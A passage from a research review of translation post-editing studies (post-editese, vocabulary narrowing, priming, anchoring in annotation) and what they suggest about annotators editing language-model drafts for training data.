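| Sports organisation, English–French | 1.54 bits | −7.8% | −26.0% |
| Insurance company, German–French | 1.53 bits | −7.8% | not available |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 1.5% for the bank. Individual words vary a lot around these averages. In the sports texts, the noun "impact" had an entropy of 2.84 bits in translation from scratch, 2.79 in edited text and 0.24 in the raw output. An entropy of 0.24 bits is what two renderings would have if they were split about 96 to 4. The editors had restored nearly all the variety. For "also" in the bank's texts, the entropy was 1.27 bits in translation from scratch, 1.02 in edited text and 0.85 in the raw output, so the editors had restored less than half.

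The results on sentence structure are more mixed. The researchers measured how often word groups changed order between source and translation, how often a word's grammatical role changed, and how much the overall sentence structure differed. Edited sports texts were significantly closer to the source in grammatical roles and overall structure. Edited insurance texts were closer only in overall structure. In the bank's texts, word groups changed order 6.6% more often after editing than in translation from scratch, the opposite of what interference would produce.

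### How much of the gap remains after editing

The figures for raw output make it possible to estimate how much of a machine's narrower usage survives editing:

share left = (gap between edited text and translation from scratch) / (gap between raw output and translation from scratch)

A share of 0% means that editing removed the whole difference, and 100% means that it removed none of it. For word translation entropy, the share is 7.8 / 26.0, or about 30%, in the sports texts and 1.5 / 21.6, or about 7%, in the bank's texts. Since the 1.5% may be due to chance, the true share for the bank's texts could be zero.

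The share left reaches higher values when calculated from Toral's type-token ratios. It is about 70% for German–English news (2.05 / 2.94), about 35% for English–German subtitles (3.86 / 10.93), and 19% for English–French subtitles, the lowest value. These percentages come from dividing the published averages, and neither paper reports them or gives a margin of error.

Editing can leave a high share of the gap between the machine draft and human translation even when the remaining gap is small. Editors of German–English news left 70% of the gap, but the draft was only 2.9% less varied than human translation. Editors of the German subtitles removed almost two-thirds of a much larger gap, yet their text still ended up further from human translation, at 3.9% compared with 2.1% for the news. The share shows how much the editing achieved, but anyone using the text needs to know the size of the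 remaining gap.

The estimates from the professional jobs are also weaker because the organisations had not saved the drafts that their translators edited. Volkart and Bouillon instead produced the raw output themselves in February 2024 with DeepL Pro, a commercial neural system. Editing left a larger share than 7% or 30% if the original drafts were more varied than DeepL's, and a smaller share if they were less varied.

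Editing also seems to have removed a smaller share of the interference when the drafts were neural. On the part-of-speech measure, about 30% of the gap in Toral's subtitles remained after editing statistical drafts, compared with 54% to 58% after editing neural ones, though the neural gap was much smaller in absolute terms. Perhaps editors have little reason to rearrange a sentence that already reads well, even if they would have structured it differently.

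### Studies that found few traces or none

*Translationese and Post-editese* (Daems, De Clercq and Macken, 2017) introduced the word "post-editese" but did not find any in its corpus of 87 edited and 87 from-scratch Dutch translations of eight English newspaper articles. The translators were 13 professionals and 10 master's students. Daems had collected the translations for a thesis completed in 2016, so the machine drafts almost certainly predate neural systems.

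For a reader test, the researchers chose the two best edited versions and the two best from-scratch versions of each article. They showed these versions in pairs to 174 people, mostly translation students, and asked which texts were edited. Of 1,392 labels, 697 were correct, which is about what guessing would produce.

The researchers also trained a classifier to sort texts into categories, using 55 features including word length, type-token ratio, parts of speech and connecting words. With the best combination of features, it reached 68% accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training texts for checking. It classified only 7 of 16 new texts correctly (44%), evidently because the selected features reflected quirks of the training texts.

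This is good evidence that careful editing leaves nothing obvious in a short text, but weaker evidence that it leaves no trace at all. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would get 7 or fewer out of 16 about one time in seven, and Daems and colleagues suggest that they may have had too little data. The articles were only about 150 words long. If such a text has 100 different words, a 4% loss of variety removes four of them, which no reader would notice. The editors had also changed the drafts heavily, with an average edit rate of 52 on a scale where 0 means an untouched draft.

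Other researchers found traces in some texts but not in others. In *Post-editese in Literary Translations* (2021), Castilho and Resende compared nine edited versions of excerpts from two novels with one human translation of each excerpt, from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The drafts came from Google Translate, which was neural by then. For *The Girl on the Train*, a thriller in fairly plain language, the edited text differed from the human translation in lexical density, length and use of pronouns, and resembled the draft. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which has a lot of wordplay, none of these differences appeared. Editors changed more in *Alice*, which may be why less of the draft survived. Vocabulary was about equally varied in the edited and human versions of both books, contrary to Toral's result. Because the study used only one human translation per book, any difference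 could also reflect one translator's habits.

The amount of editing matters in other texts too. Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019), in *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?*, had professionals and students do light and full edits of news and literature translated by the same system. They found traces of the machine draft mainly after light editing and in certain kinds of text, and full editing brought the result closer to human translation. Volkart and Bouillon (2023), in *Are post-editese features really universal?*, examined four proposed features of edited text in two language pairs with three systems. Both the language pair and the system strongly affected all four, which is evidence against a set of features common to all edited text.

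### Overused phrases

Averages over a whole vocabulary can hide a strong effect on a few expressions. In *Current evidence of post-editese* (2023), Farrell looks for "markers", phrases that editors translate in fewer different correct ways than people working from scratch. He had identified several in an earlier experiment with students translating from English into Italian. In 2018 he tested one of them, "there are", by giving six professionals a text that contained it five times. The three who edited a Google Translate draft all left at least one *ci sono*, the most common Italian equivalent, while the three who translated from scratch never used it.

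He repeated the exercise five years later with 42 students and drafts from DeepL. One Wikipedia extract contained "there are" four times. DeepL's draft had *ci sono* three times and *vi sono*, a slightly more formal equivalent, once.

| Rendering of "there are" | From scratch | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| *ci sono* | 36 (50%) | 52 (65%) |
| *vi sono* | 5 (7%) | 19 (24%) |
| Anything else | 31 (43%) | 9 (11%) |

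This experiment avoids several of the earlier problems because both groups had the same source text and the same training, and the draft is the one the editors saw. The full counts give an entropy of about 2.6 bits for translation from scratch, 1.5 for edited text and 0.8 for the draft, so roughly 64% of the gap between the draft and translation from scratch remained after editing. But this figure is for one phrase, which Farrell chose because it had worked well as a marker before.

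The results also suggest that the effect is weakening. Counting *ci sono* now identified 75% of the edited texts and 72% of the others, and a second marker, "people", identified 70%. These rates are probably optimistic, because Farrell set the threshold using the same texts he was classifying. DeepL's translations had also become more varied. It translated "there are" as *ci sono* 90% of the time in 2018, but 50% of the time in a longer text in 2023, the same rate as the human translators. Google Translate still used only three renderings in that text, compared with eight for DeepL and fourteen for the human translators.

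Farrell's instructions probably limited the effect as well. He asked the students for the quality of a published human translation but did not tell them to keep as much of the draft as possible, though industry guidelines commonly do. Since DeepL's phrases were acceptable, editors following that rule would have kept them all. The students still took between 40% and 48% less time than when translating from scratch, so they made the usual time saving despite the extra freedom.

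### Vocabulary shared between editors

Schumacher's *Exploration des répercussions de la TA neuronale sur la langue cible* (2025) analyses French translations of three short English articles, made by Belgian students in 2018 and 2021. There are 24 or 25 translations for each method across the three articles. The table counts different words by their dictionary form, and its last column counts the places where word groups changed order relative to the English.

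| Method | Total words | Different words | Changes of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, from scratch | 9,778 | 954 | 1,651 |
| 2018, edited Bing draft (statistical) | 9,565 | 728 | 934 |
| 2018, edited DeepL draft (neural) | 9,712 | 658 | 1,219 |
| 2021, from scratch | 9,838 | 1,045 | 1,397 |
| 2021, edited Google draft (neural) | 9,405 | 800 | 998 |
| 2021, edited DeepL draft (neural) | 9,603 | 742 | 1,133 |

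The students used about 30% fewer different words when they worked from DeepL drafts, in both years. This is a far larger drop than any in Toral's data, probably because each total combines several versions of the same articles. Eight people translating a sentence independently will choose a wider range of words than eight people editing the same draft, since many of the editors will keep the draft's words. Schumacher also calculated the type-token ratio for each segment and averaged the results, which makes the measure less sensitive to repetition between distant parts of the collection. On that measure the drop was only about 5%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the students' versions resembling each other, while each version on its own is only slightly less varied than a translation from scratch.

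Sentence length and lexical density were almost the same for all methods. Schumacher suspects this is because the participants were students. She reports raw counts without significance tests, but the differences point in the same direction in both years and with every system.

### Which findings replicate

The narrower choice of words is the most consistent result. It appears in Toral's datasets, both of Farrell's extracts, both years of Schumacher's data and two of the three professional datasets, and the third tends in the same direction. Volkart and Bouillon also cite a 2016 study by Martikainen and Kübler of medical summaries in French, with about 500,000 words in each of two collections. In that study, editors of statistical machine translation drafts also overused the most frequent translations. The two novel excerpts are the main exception.

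There is fairly good evidence that post-edited text stays close to the source's sentence structure. Toral and Schumacher both found this, and both found the effect was weaker with neural drafts than with statistical ones. Results from professional jobs only partly agree.

Length and lexical density are not reliable general signs of editing. Toral found that edited sentences stayed closer to the source in length, while Schumacher found no difference. Volkart and Bouillon found the reverse of Toral's result at the investment bank, where edited French was 37.2% longer than the English and French translated from scratch was 30.8% longer. Toral notes that his reasoning about length does not apply to neural systems, which, unlike rule-based and statistical systems, don't limit how many translated words each source word can produce.

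None of the editors in these experiments worked on a draft from a large language model. Schumacher published in 2025, but her newest texts are from 2021. Farrell's results show that a neural system's output can become more varied within five years, so the size of the effect with today's drafts is unknown.

### Traces to expect in edited responses

Applying this to model answers is again an inference. If annotators treat a model's draft as translators treat a machine translation, the wording of edited responses should vary less than that of responses written from scratch, but more than that of the drafts. A single edited response may look no different from a human one, but a thousand edited responses should share more openings, transitions and favourite words than a thousand written independently.

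Careful annotators would not prevent this, because they judge one answer at a time. An ordinary phrase that appears in three times as many answers as it should is much harder to spot than the emojis and apologies that Meta wrote rules against. Asking reviewers to pick out the edited responses wouldn't show whether traces remain either, since readers in the Dutch experiment could only guess.

The findings about sentence structure apply less directly to edited model drafts. In translation, a draft that follows the source's grammar passes it on to the edited text, but a prompt usually has no comparable structure. The closest equivalent would be the organisation of the draft, such as the order of its points, the number of paragraphs and the use of lists. Annotators probably leave these unchanged even more often than individual words, because changing them means rewriting the answer.

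In translation, estimates of the share of the machine draft's traces left after editing range from 7% to 70%, depending on the measure, the languages, the system and the amount of editing. That range is too wide to predict how much would remain in edited model drafts. The share should be higher when annotators are told to fix only errors, and lower when they have the time and permission to reword acceptable sentences.

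A developer could directly measure how much of a model draft's phrasing remains after editing. Several annotators would answer each prompt from scratch, and several others of similar skill would edit a model's draft. Farrell's method would work here, but word translation entropy would not, because it needs a source word. The developer would use one set of prompts to find phrases that are more frequent in the drafts than in the answers written from scratch, then count those phrases in all three kinds of text on another set. The same division as before would give the share left after editing. The developer would have to save the original drafts, which the translation departments had failed to do. If the phrases were no more frequent in the edited responses than in those written from scratch, the prediction would be wrong for those phrases, even if it holds for translation.

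## The case that translation is a poor guide to editing model answers

Those who think editing is harmless and those who think it leaves traces both assume that annotators edit model answers much as translators edit machine translations. Critics can challenge that assumption on three grounds. A prompt doesn't fix what an answer has to convey the way a source text does for a translation, so the writer has to decide. Translators are trained for their work, but annotators may be less reliable on a subject than the model whose answers they edit. And edited answers are used to train models as well as being read by people.

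Researchers have defended parts of this argument in print. In *What Comes Next?* (2023), Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues found that people's texts vary much more in conversation than in translation. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes annotators' writing skill as a limit on what a model can learn from them. Neither work deals with editing, so the extension to edited answers is a reconstruction of what a critic could say.

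### A prompt leaves more to decide

People given the same writing task may produce different texts because they want to say different things or because they word the same thing differently. Translation settles the writer's goal "almost unequivocally", as Giulianelli and colleagues put it, so translations of the same text differ mostly in wording, while replies in a conversation can differ in both goal and wording.

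They compared four kinds of text, using datasets with at least five human responses to each input: English–German translations, simplified sentences, stories written from prompts on Reddit, and replies in short everyday conversations. One of their measures is

distance = words without a match in the other text / total words in both texts

Of the 11 words in "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog ran after the cat", 3 have no match in the other sentence, so the distance is 3/11, or 0.27. In the paper, "Fantastic, thank you!" and "I asked you first" are both replies to "How is your day?" They share only "you", so their distance is 0.71. The researchers calculated similar distances for parts of speech and for meaning.

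Translations and simplified sentences varied little. Conversational replies varied most on all three measures (vocabulary, grammar and meaning), and many pairs of replies shared almost no words. Stories were close to conversation in vocabulary and meaning but close to translation in grammar. The variation among conversational replies may be somewhat inflated, because each annotator wrote up to three replies to the same conversation and could deliberately make them different.

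If someone asked whether to rent or buy a home, one writer would begin with costs, another would ask how long the person plans to stay, and another would recommend buying. An annotator editing a draft starts with these choices already made. If every point in the draft is correct, the annotator has no error to fix, and may never think of a missing point or question the recommendation.

Entropy, the measure used earlier for translated words, shows how much variety this could cost. If G is the content a writer chooses and Y is the finished text, and the content is clear from the text, then

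H(Y) = H(G) + H(Y | G)

Suppose writers are equally likely to choose any of eight sets of points, and then any of four ways to word the set they chose. The points contribute 3 bits and the wording 2, for a total of 5. In translation, the source fixes the content, so H(G) is close to 0 and only the 2 bits of wording remain. An editor who keeps a draft's points but rewords it as freely as someone writing from scratch would lose nothing in translation, but would lose 3 of the 5 bits in the open-ended task.

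Comparisons of post-editing with translation from scratch can't detect a loss of this kind when both groups have to convey the same source. The estimates of 7% to 70% for the traces left after editing cover only wording and grammar. Translation studies may therefore understate how strongly a draft answer influences the edited response.

The size of the loss also depends on how varied the drafts are. Giulianelli and colleagues found that stories and replies from two language models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, varied more than people's, while translations from a neural system varied less. Drafts from those two language models might not have narrowed a dataset at all. But developers had not trained them on human preferences, as they now routinely do with language models. Meta's researchers sampled 25 answers to each of 20 prompts and found that this training made Llama 2's answers to factual questions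 much more alike, while answers to creative prompts stayed more varied.

The missing source text also makes errors harder to find. A translation editor who reads English can see from the source that "train of thought" has nothing to do with railways, but an annotator checking a drug dose in a draft answer has to know the correct dose or look it up. Translation experiments therefore probably overstate how much editing improves the accuracy of model answers when the prompt provides nothing to check them against.

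*An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2010 paper by Koehn as evidence that people who don't know the source language can still improve a translation by editing it. Many prompts come with something like a source, such as a document to summarise, a program to run or, in Meta's case, an image to discuss. The comparison with translation should work better for these prompts than for requests for advice.

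### What annotators know

Most translation experiments studied professional translators or translation students. Annotators may have no comparable expertise in the subjects they write about, and a model's draft may be better than anything they could write themselves.

Meta's researchers set aside millions of fine-tuning examples from outside datasets and used a smaller number that annotators wrote for Meta. The model improved notably, and they stopped collecting after 27,540 examples. In 2023 they compared 180 of the human examples with the resulting model's answers and were surprised to find the model's answers "often competitive". They decided that annotators' time might be better spent choosing between model answers than writing new ones.

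*Llama 2* gives no scores for the 180 comparisons and doesn't say who judged them, so this is more an observation than an experimental result. It may also reflect which annotators Meta hired, since data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance.

The researchers' explanation would apply to other developers too. Annotators differ in how well they write, and a model that learns to reproduce their answers also learns from the worst ones. The researchers argue that its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People can still judge answers they couldn't have written.

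Editing combines writing with judging, so this argument supports it in one way and weakens it in another. An annotator with a good draft can submit an answer better than they could write themselves, which favours edited responses over handwritten ones. But they will also miss errors that an expert would catch, and may introduce new ones. Google's researchers attributed the success of edited translations to people and machines noticing different errors. That advantage shrinks if the annotator knows less than the model, and experiments with professional translators would then overstate how much human editing adds.

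Developers have relied more on machine-written examples since Llama 2. Models already produced most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data in 2024. By 2026 translation had made the same shift, at least at Cohere. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model that Cohere built to translate between 50 languages. The company used human translations only in the first of five training stages.

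To produce better examples, Cohere had one of its internal systems write a draft and a stronger language model edit it. A language model then scored both versions, and Cohere kept the pair only if the edited one scored higher. Cohere also compared translations from an early version of its model with existing human translations. When the model's translation was better, Cohere dropped the source text as too easy to be useful for training.

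Cohere's preference data came from a similar process. One model marked the errors in the trained model's drafts and another corrected them, for up to ten rounds. Cohere used the final version as the preferred translation and the original draft as the rejected one, as Meta did with human edits. Preference training raised the average quality score from 76.2% to 80.1%.

That is evidence that model editors can produce useful training data, but not that they do it better than people. Kocmi and colleagues report no comparison with human edits, which they say are scarce and hard to scale. Language models also assigned the quality scores, so any wording that the editing models tend to produce and the judging models tend to score highly could count as an improvement. A later training stage, which used a model judge's scores as its reward, made translation worse in a few languages with little training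 data. The researchers blame the judge's weakness in those languages.

Human evaluators also found that early versions of the model struggled with tone, formality and idioms. To improve formality, Cohere collected existing text in eight languages, had a model translate it into English, and trained the new model to produce the original text from the translation. Although Cohere relied heavily on model editors, it still used text from outside the model to teach it an appropriate level of formality.

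### When a model does the editing

Meta's annotators could improve an answer by giving the model feedback and having it revise the text. Research on human post-editors is a good guide to these revisions only if models edit roughly as people do, and in translation they don't seem to.

*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) used a dataset in which professionals had translated 960 English passages into 54 languages and human editors had revised the translations. The researchers asked six language models, from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 families, to edit the same human translations "if necessary". Anyone can download these models, and more capable ones exist.

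Human editors changed 52.2% of the translations that passed a quality filter, while the models changed between 87% and 99%, depending on the model and the type of text. Without the filter, human editors changed an average of 42.8% across languages, not far from the 35.4% of human translations that editors changed in Google's English–German comparison.

People were also slightly more likely to change a translation that followed the English closely, while models were more likely to change a freer one. Marmonier and colleagues describe this as a fundamental misalignment, but the tendencies are weak. The correlation between literalness and being changed is 0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models. Squaring these correlations shows that literalness explains about 0.1% of the variation for people and at most about 1% for models.

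Only the largest Gemma model's edits improved the translations' average score on MetricX, an automatic measure of errors on which lower is better. The original human translations averaged 3.02. The largest Gemma model's edits averaged 2.76 and 2.90 in two settings, and the other models' edits averaged between 3.05 and 5.73. However, the measure puts the models at a disadvantage because it compares each version with the human-edited translation, and more than half of the human-edited translations were identical to the originals.

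These figures count any change, however small, and the drafts were human translations, so they don't show how much a model would change in another model's answer. But if models edit answers as readily as they edit translations, an annotator who briefly asks for one correction could get back an answer that the model has reworded throughout. Estimates of the traces that human editors leave would be of little use for such data.

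### A training algorithm as the reader

Translation researchers judge an edited text mainly by how it serves human readers, but a developer needs to know what a model will learn from it, and the two assessments could differ. For example, someone reading one Italian text can't tell that edited texts in general overuse *ci sono*. A model can learn the higher frequency even though every use is correct, because training adds up the loss over all the examples.

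This difference suggests that traces too small to bother a reader could still matter in training data, so edited answers could get good ratings and still make poor training examples. Only experiments that train models on edited text can show how large the effect is.

### Editing machine summaries

Summarisation is more open than translation because the writer decides what to include, but an editor can still check the summary against the original document. If the translation results apply to open-ended answers, they should also apply to summaries.

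Lai and colleagues tested this with 72 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, all with expertise in writing, journalism or communication. Half summarised ten Reddit posts each, averaging about 244 words, and half ten British news articles each, averaging about 223. In each half, 12 people wrote from scratch, 12 edited machine drafts and 12 edited summaries written by people. Nobody told the participants where the drafts came from.

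The machine drafts came from Pegasus, a neural summarisation system that predates today's large language models. The human drafts were the Reddit authors' own short summaries and the journalists' introductory sentences. A separate group of crowd workers rated the results for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The table compares editing with writing from scratch on overall quality and time.

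| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, machine draft | Worse (p = 0.03) | No significant difference |
| Quality, human draft | Worse (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Time, machine draft | No significant difference | Faster, but not significantly (p = 0.11) |
| Time, human draft | Slower (p = 0.03) | No significant difference |

Editing always improved the draft, but it never produced significantly better summaries than writing from scratch. The translation evidence is more favourable to editing, which often matched or beat translation from scratch and usually saved time. Lai and colleagues conclude that editing was more efficient for news and slower for Reddit, but the gain on news could be due to chance. The slowdown on Reddit came from editing the human drafts, which were often poorly written and sometimes added details that were not in the post.

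The study is too limited to show that the task caused the difference. Weak drafts also gave no quality advantage in Google's translation experiment, so the drafts from Pegasus may be the reason. Each participant worked in only one condition, so a few strong writers in the from-scratch group could have raised its average. The reported p-values also match a test that treats the 120 summaries in each group as independent, although only 12 people wrote them. Such a test makes the differences look more certain than they are.

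Half of the participants summarising British news said they lacked background knowledge, for example about cricket or the government, compared with 8% of those summarising Reddit posts. Lai and colleagues think the drafts helped those who lacked it by giving them a starting point. That fits the finding that machine drafts save translators more time on specialised texts, but the researchers did not test the effect of knowledge separately. Participants found drafts less useful when they were inaccurate or left out important points.

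The comments also give some direct support to the claim that a draft determines content. One participant said the summaries discouraged them from working out the main points themselves, so they would "edit a few things, but not add anything major". This person was editing a journalist's summary, which suggests that any draft, even a human-written one, can have this effect. Another participant avoided the problem by writing a summary before looking at the draft.

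The amount people edited was not strongly related to the quality of the draft. Some rewrote good summaries in their own style, and others left poor ones almost untouched. Lai and colleagues mention a similar pattern in a 2021 trial by Moramarco and others, in which three physicians edited machine-written notes of medical consultations. Editing was faster than writing from scratch, but one doctor corrected only substantial problems while another edited the notes extensively. A developer therefore can't assume that annotators will put the most effort into the worst drafts.

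A stronger test would use better drafts and a range of prompts, from translations and summaries to requests for advice. Each annotator would answer some prompts from scratch and edit drafts for others, and the researchers would count how many points different people's answers to the same prompt shared. If critics of the comparison are right, editing should increase this overlap much more for advice than for translation. If the increase is about the same for every kind of prompt, translation is a better guide than they think.

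## Why editors stay close to the draft

People who agree that edited text keeps much of the draft's wording can disagree about why. Those who think editing is harmless can blame working conditions, since clients pay less for editing than for translating, want it quickly and ask editors to change little. On this view, a developer that paid more and asked for more changes would get rid of most traces of the draft. Those who expect traces to last think that reading the draft is enough to cause them, so better conditions would help only a little.

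### Four explanations

Priming is the tendency to reuse a word or structure that one has just seen. *Syntactic Variance and Priming Effects in Translation* (Bangalore, Behrens et al., 2016) describes an experiment by Chen and others in which people read a sentence in English or Chinese and then described a picture in the other language. They were more likely to use a passive after reading one. They had no draft to edit, so priming can't be just a side effect of saving work or following instructions. The experiment doesn't show how much priming affects editing.

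*Why Translation Is Difficult* (Carl and Schaeffer, 2017) models translation as two simultaneous processes. Reading the source activates words and structures that the two languages share, and the translator starts producing a literal version almost automatically. The translator also monitors the result and stops when something sounds wrong or doesn't fit the context. With a machine draft, the literal version is already on the screen, and a correct phrase is unlikely to make the editor stop.

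A simpler explanation is that editors want to save effort. Rewording a sentence takes thought and typing, and editors paid by the word earn less per hour the more they reword. They may also be following instructions to keep whatever is acceptable. Or the draft may already be right, and the editor would have written the same thing without it.

This last explanation works best for sentences with only one good translation, because everyone will arrive at it. If a sentence has ten good translations, the editor doesn't need to change a correct draft. But that doesn't explain why editors free to choose any of the ten would pick the draft's version more often than other translators do.

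The explanations make different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

| Explanation | More time, or hourly pay | Permission to reword | A worse draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Little difference | Little difference | Some faults survive |
| Saving effort | Editors change more | Little difference without more time | Faults that are hard to fix survive |
| Instructions | Little difference | Editors change more | Editors fix faults and leave the rest |
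| Draft already right | Little difference | Little difference | Editors fix the faults |

Green and colleagues found that edited translations were much closer to the draft than translations by people who never saw it. This counts against the idea that editors would have written the same text anyway, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three explanations.

### Several translators of the same text

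Carl and Schaeffer used a collection of six short English texts that many people had translated into Danish, German, Spanish, Hindi, Japanese or Chinese, some from scratch and some by editing. With several versions of each text, the researchers could calculate word translation entropy for every source word in its context. They also converted it into perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H

For example, 22 people translated a sentence beginning "He was given four life sentences" into Spanish. All of them translated "four" as *cuatro*, which gives an entropy of 0 and a perplexity of 1. They dealt with "given" in 14 different ways, some more common than others, which gives an entropy of 3.55 bits and a perplexity of about 12, the same as for a choice among 12 equally likely words.

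For German and Spanish, Carl and Schaeffer compared about eight edited versions of each text, based on drafts from statistical systems, with about eight versions translated from scratch. Perplexity was lower in the edited versions for every part of speech, though they report no significance test for this. The edited versions were also more literal. The share of words whose translation directly followed the previous word's translation was 6.7 percentage points higher.

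One of their examples is the phrase "In a gesture sure to rattle the Chinese Government". The German draft translated the opening word for word as *In einer Geste*, which is understandable but unidiomatic, and editors often left it. Translators working from scratch wrote phrases like *Als Geste* ("as a gesture"), which is about four times as common in German books, or *Als Zeichen des Widerstandes* ("as a sign of resistance"). The editors who left the draft's wording kept a worse phrase than their colleagues produced unaided, so it is hard to argue that they kept it because it was already right.

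Carl and Schaeffer attribute this to heavy priming, but editors would produce the same pattern if they noticed the clumsy phrase and decided it wasn't worth fixing. Their timing data show that editors did not simply accept whatever they saw. Words with more possible translations took longer to produce, and this effect was stronger in editing than in translation from scratch. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, since words with many alternatives were also difficult for the statistical systems to translate.

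In *The role of syntactic variation in translation and post-editing* (2015), Bangalore, Behrens and colleagues studied sentence structure instead of words. They labelled the translations by clause type, active or passive voice, and type of object. For example, "The dog chased the cat" is an independent clause in the active voice with a direct object. If all translators of a sentence use the same structure, its syntactic variation is zero.

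People translating from scratch spent longer reading and translating sentences with more syntactic variation, presumably because they were choosing between structures. When people edited drafts, variation had no detectable effect on how long they read the source. The researchers take this as a sign that the draft had primed the editors, so they no longer had to choose. But the missing effect is weak evidence for priming, because it could also appear if editors saved effort by reading a usable draft and only glancing at the source.

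Toral, summarizing the research, adds that the edited texts had less syntactic variation. Any of the reasons for keeping a draft would also explain this.

Translators working from scratch also tend to keep the structure of the source text they have just read. In a 2016 study of translation from English into German, Danish and Spanish, Bangalore and colleagues found that median entropy, a measure of variation, was almost one bit lower when a translation kept the structure of the English sentence. However, they counted every such translation as "primed", even when the English structure was simply the best choice in the other language. They also expected priming to reduce the extra reading time that comes with more variation, but found no significant reduction.

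### What instructions change

A better way to separate the explanations is to change the instructions and see whether the text changes. Čulo and Nitzke (2016), in *Patterns of Terminological Variation in Post-editing and of Cognate Use*, had 21 translation students work on six English texts of about 150 words each, three from a dishwasher manual and three from medicine leaflets. For each text, equal numbers of students translated it into German from scratch, lightly edited a machine draft, or fully edited one, and no student worked on the same text twice. The drafts came from Google Translate, then still a statistical system.

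The drafts contained 277 different nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The combined light edits contained 330, the full edits 384 and the translations from scratch 488. Full editing closed about a third of the gap between light editing and translation from scratch (54 of 158 words). Like Schumacher's totals, these counts mostly reflect how much the students' versions resembled one another. They come without a significance test, but they suggest that instructions matter and that asking for full editing is not enough to produce as much variety as translation from scratch.

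Čulo and Nitzke also told the full editors to correct inconsistent terminology, because a technical text in German should normally use one term for one thing. They measured consistency with perplexity, where a value of 1 means a translator always used the same term. The table lists the terms that varied in the drafts.

| Term | Draft | Full edit | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| dishwasher (first text) | 2.81 | 2.07 | 1.23 |
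| dishwasher (second text) | 1.96 | 1.48 | 1 |
| chickenpox | 1.75 | 1.82 | 1 |
| upper filter assembly | 1.89 | 1 | 1.75 |

The instructions covered all four of these, but the editors made only the last fully consistent. The variation in the other three was a fault in the draft, and translators working from scratch mostly or entirely avoided it. So the variation cannot have remained because the editors were told to change little or because the draft was already right.

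The draft also helped with other terms. Six, such as "vaccine" and "rinse aid", were consistent in the drafts and stayed consistent after editing, while students translating from scratch varied four of them. The edited texts were consistent on seven of the ten terms, and the translations from scratch on four. Editors stayed close to the draft whether that improved the terminology or made it worse.

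Čulo and Nitzke suggest that people who edit may skip the final read-through in which a translator would normally notice inconsistent terms. That would be a working habit, which a developer could change. But in Nunes Vieira (2017), *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, seven of the nine people who edited French news while thinking aloud went through the text a second time. Another 19 people edited the same texts with an eye tracker, which the researcher used to find the passages that took the most mental effort. Effort was associated with thoughts about vocabulary and grammar, but not with thoughts about how the text held together or who would read it. If annotators are similar, they will work hardest on a draft's words and sentences, and may give less attention to its overall plan.

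Nunes Vieira's instructions also show why it is hard to tell, in most editing experiments, what keeps editors close to the draft. Participants had to produce publishable English, work as fast as possible, and keep the draft's suggestion when they couldn't work out what a French word meant. Time pressure and instructions could both have kept them close to the draft, in addition to any priming.

Farrell's students overused *ci sono* even though they had no instruction to preserve the draft. Instructions to change little therefore can't have caused the overuse, although the students may have wanted to finish quickly.

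### Creative translation

Literary translation is a useful test because a good translation often has to move away from the wording of the source. In *Creativity in translation*, Guerberof Arenas and Toral (2022) compared three versions of a Kurt Vonnegut story in both Catalan and Dutch: a translation from scratch, an edited draft, and raw output from a neural system trained on literature.

They defined creativity as novelty combined with acceptability. To measure novelty, they counted how often the translation departed from a literal rendering in passages that call for an inventive solution. To measure acceptability, they had reviewers mark errors. A literal translation therefore gets little credit for novelty even if it has no errors, and many errors lower the acceptability score of an inventive one.

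In all the reviewers' scores, translation from scratch came first, the edited version second and the raw output last. The raw output solved translation problems literally, and the experts thought the edited version was often unfit for publication. The researchers conclude that the draft constrained the translators. The quality of the draft doesn't easily explain this result, because an inventive passage has no single right translation. The translators could still have been saving effort, because a new solution requires discarding a finished sentence and starting again.

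General readers may not notice the difference, however. In a 2020 experiment by the same researchers, translation from scratch again scored highest for creativity, but readers' responses to it and to the edited version did not differ significantly. The edited version was marginally ahead on enjoyment. Raw machine output did significantly worse on every measure. A developer who asks users to rate single stories could therefore miss a loss of creativity that professional reviewers would see.

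### Worse drafts and corrected parses

A worse machine draft can lead to a worse translation even after a professional edits it. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) gave professional English–Spanish translators drafts from systems of different quality, which were almost certainly statistical. Each additional point on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, reduced editing time by about 3–4%. Editors changed the worst system's drafts the most, but the finished translations were still the worst. The editors evidently accepted some faults that they would not have produced themselves, or introduced new ones while making so many changes.

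An experiment outside translation shows more clearly how people come to accept faults. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied how people label grammar. Annotators label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "The dog chased the cat", "cat" is a noun that depends on "chased" as its object. Researchers use such labels to train and test parsers, programs that analyse grammar automatically. To save time, they often have a parser label the text first and people correct its labels. The justification for this practice came from a 1993 experiment with part-of-speech labels, in which correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate than labelling from scratch.

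Berzak and colleagues had five experienced student annotators work on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They assigned the jobs at random for each sentence:

- One person labelled the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected those labels.
- A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo.
- A fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG.
- The fifth, who had not worked on the sentence, judged the three corrected versions wherever they differed.

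The people making corrections all had the same instructions and did not know whether a person or a parser had produced the labels. They also had to mark every word as approved or corrected. Differences in instructions therefore can't explain the result, and neither can failure to look at a word.

The table shows how many words each parser labelled correctly, for both dependency and relation, when the researchers scored it against each corrected version.

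| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human labels | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
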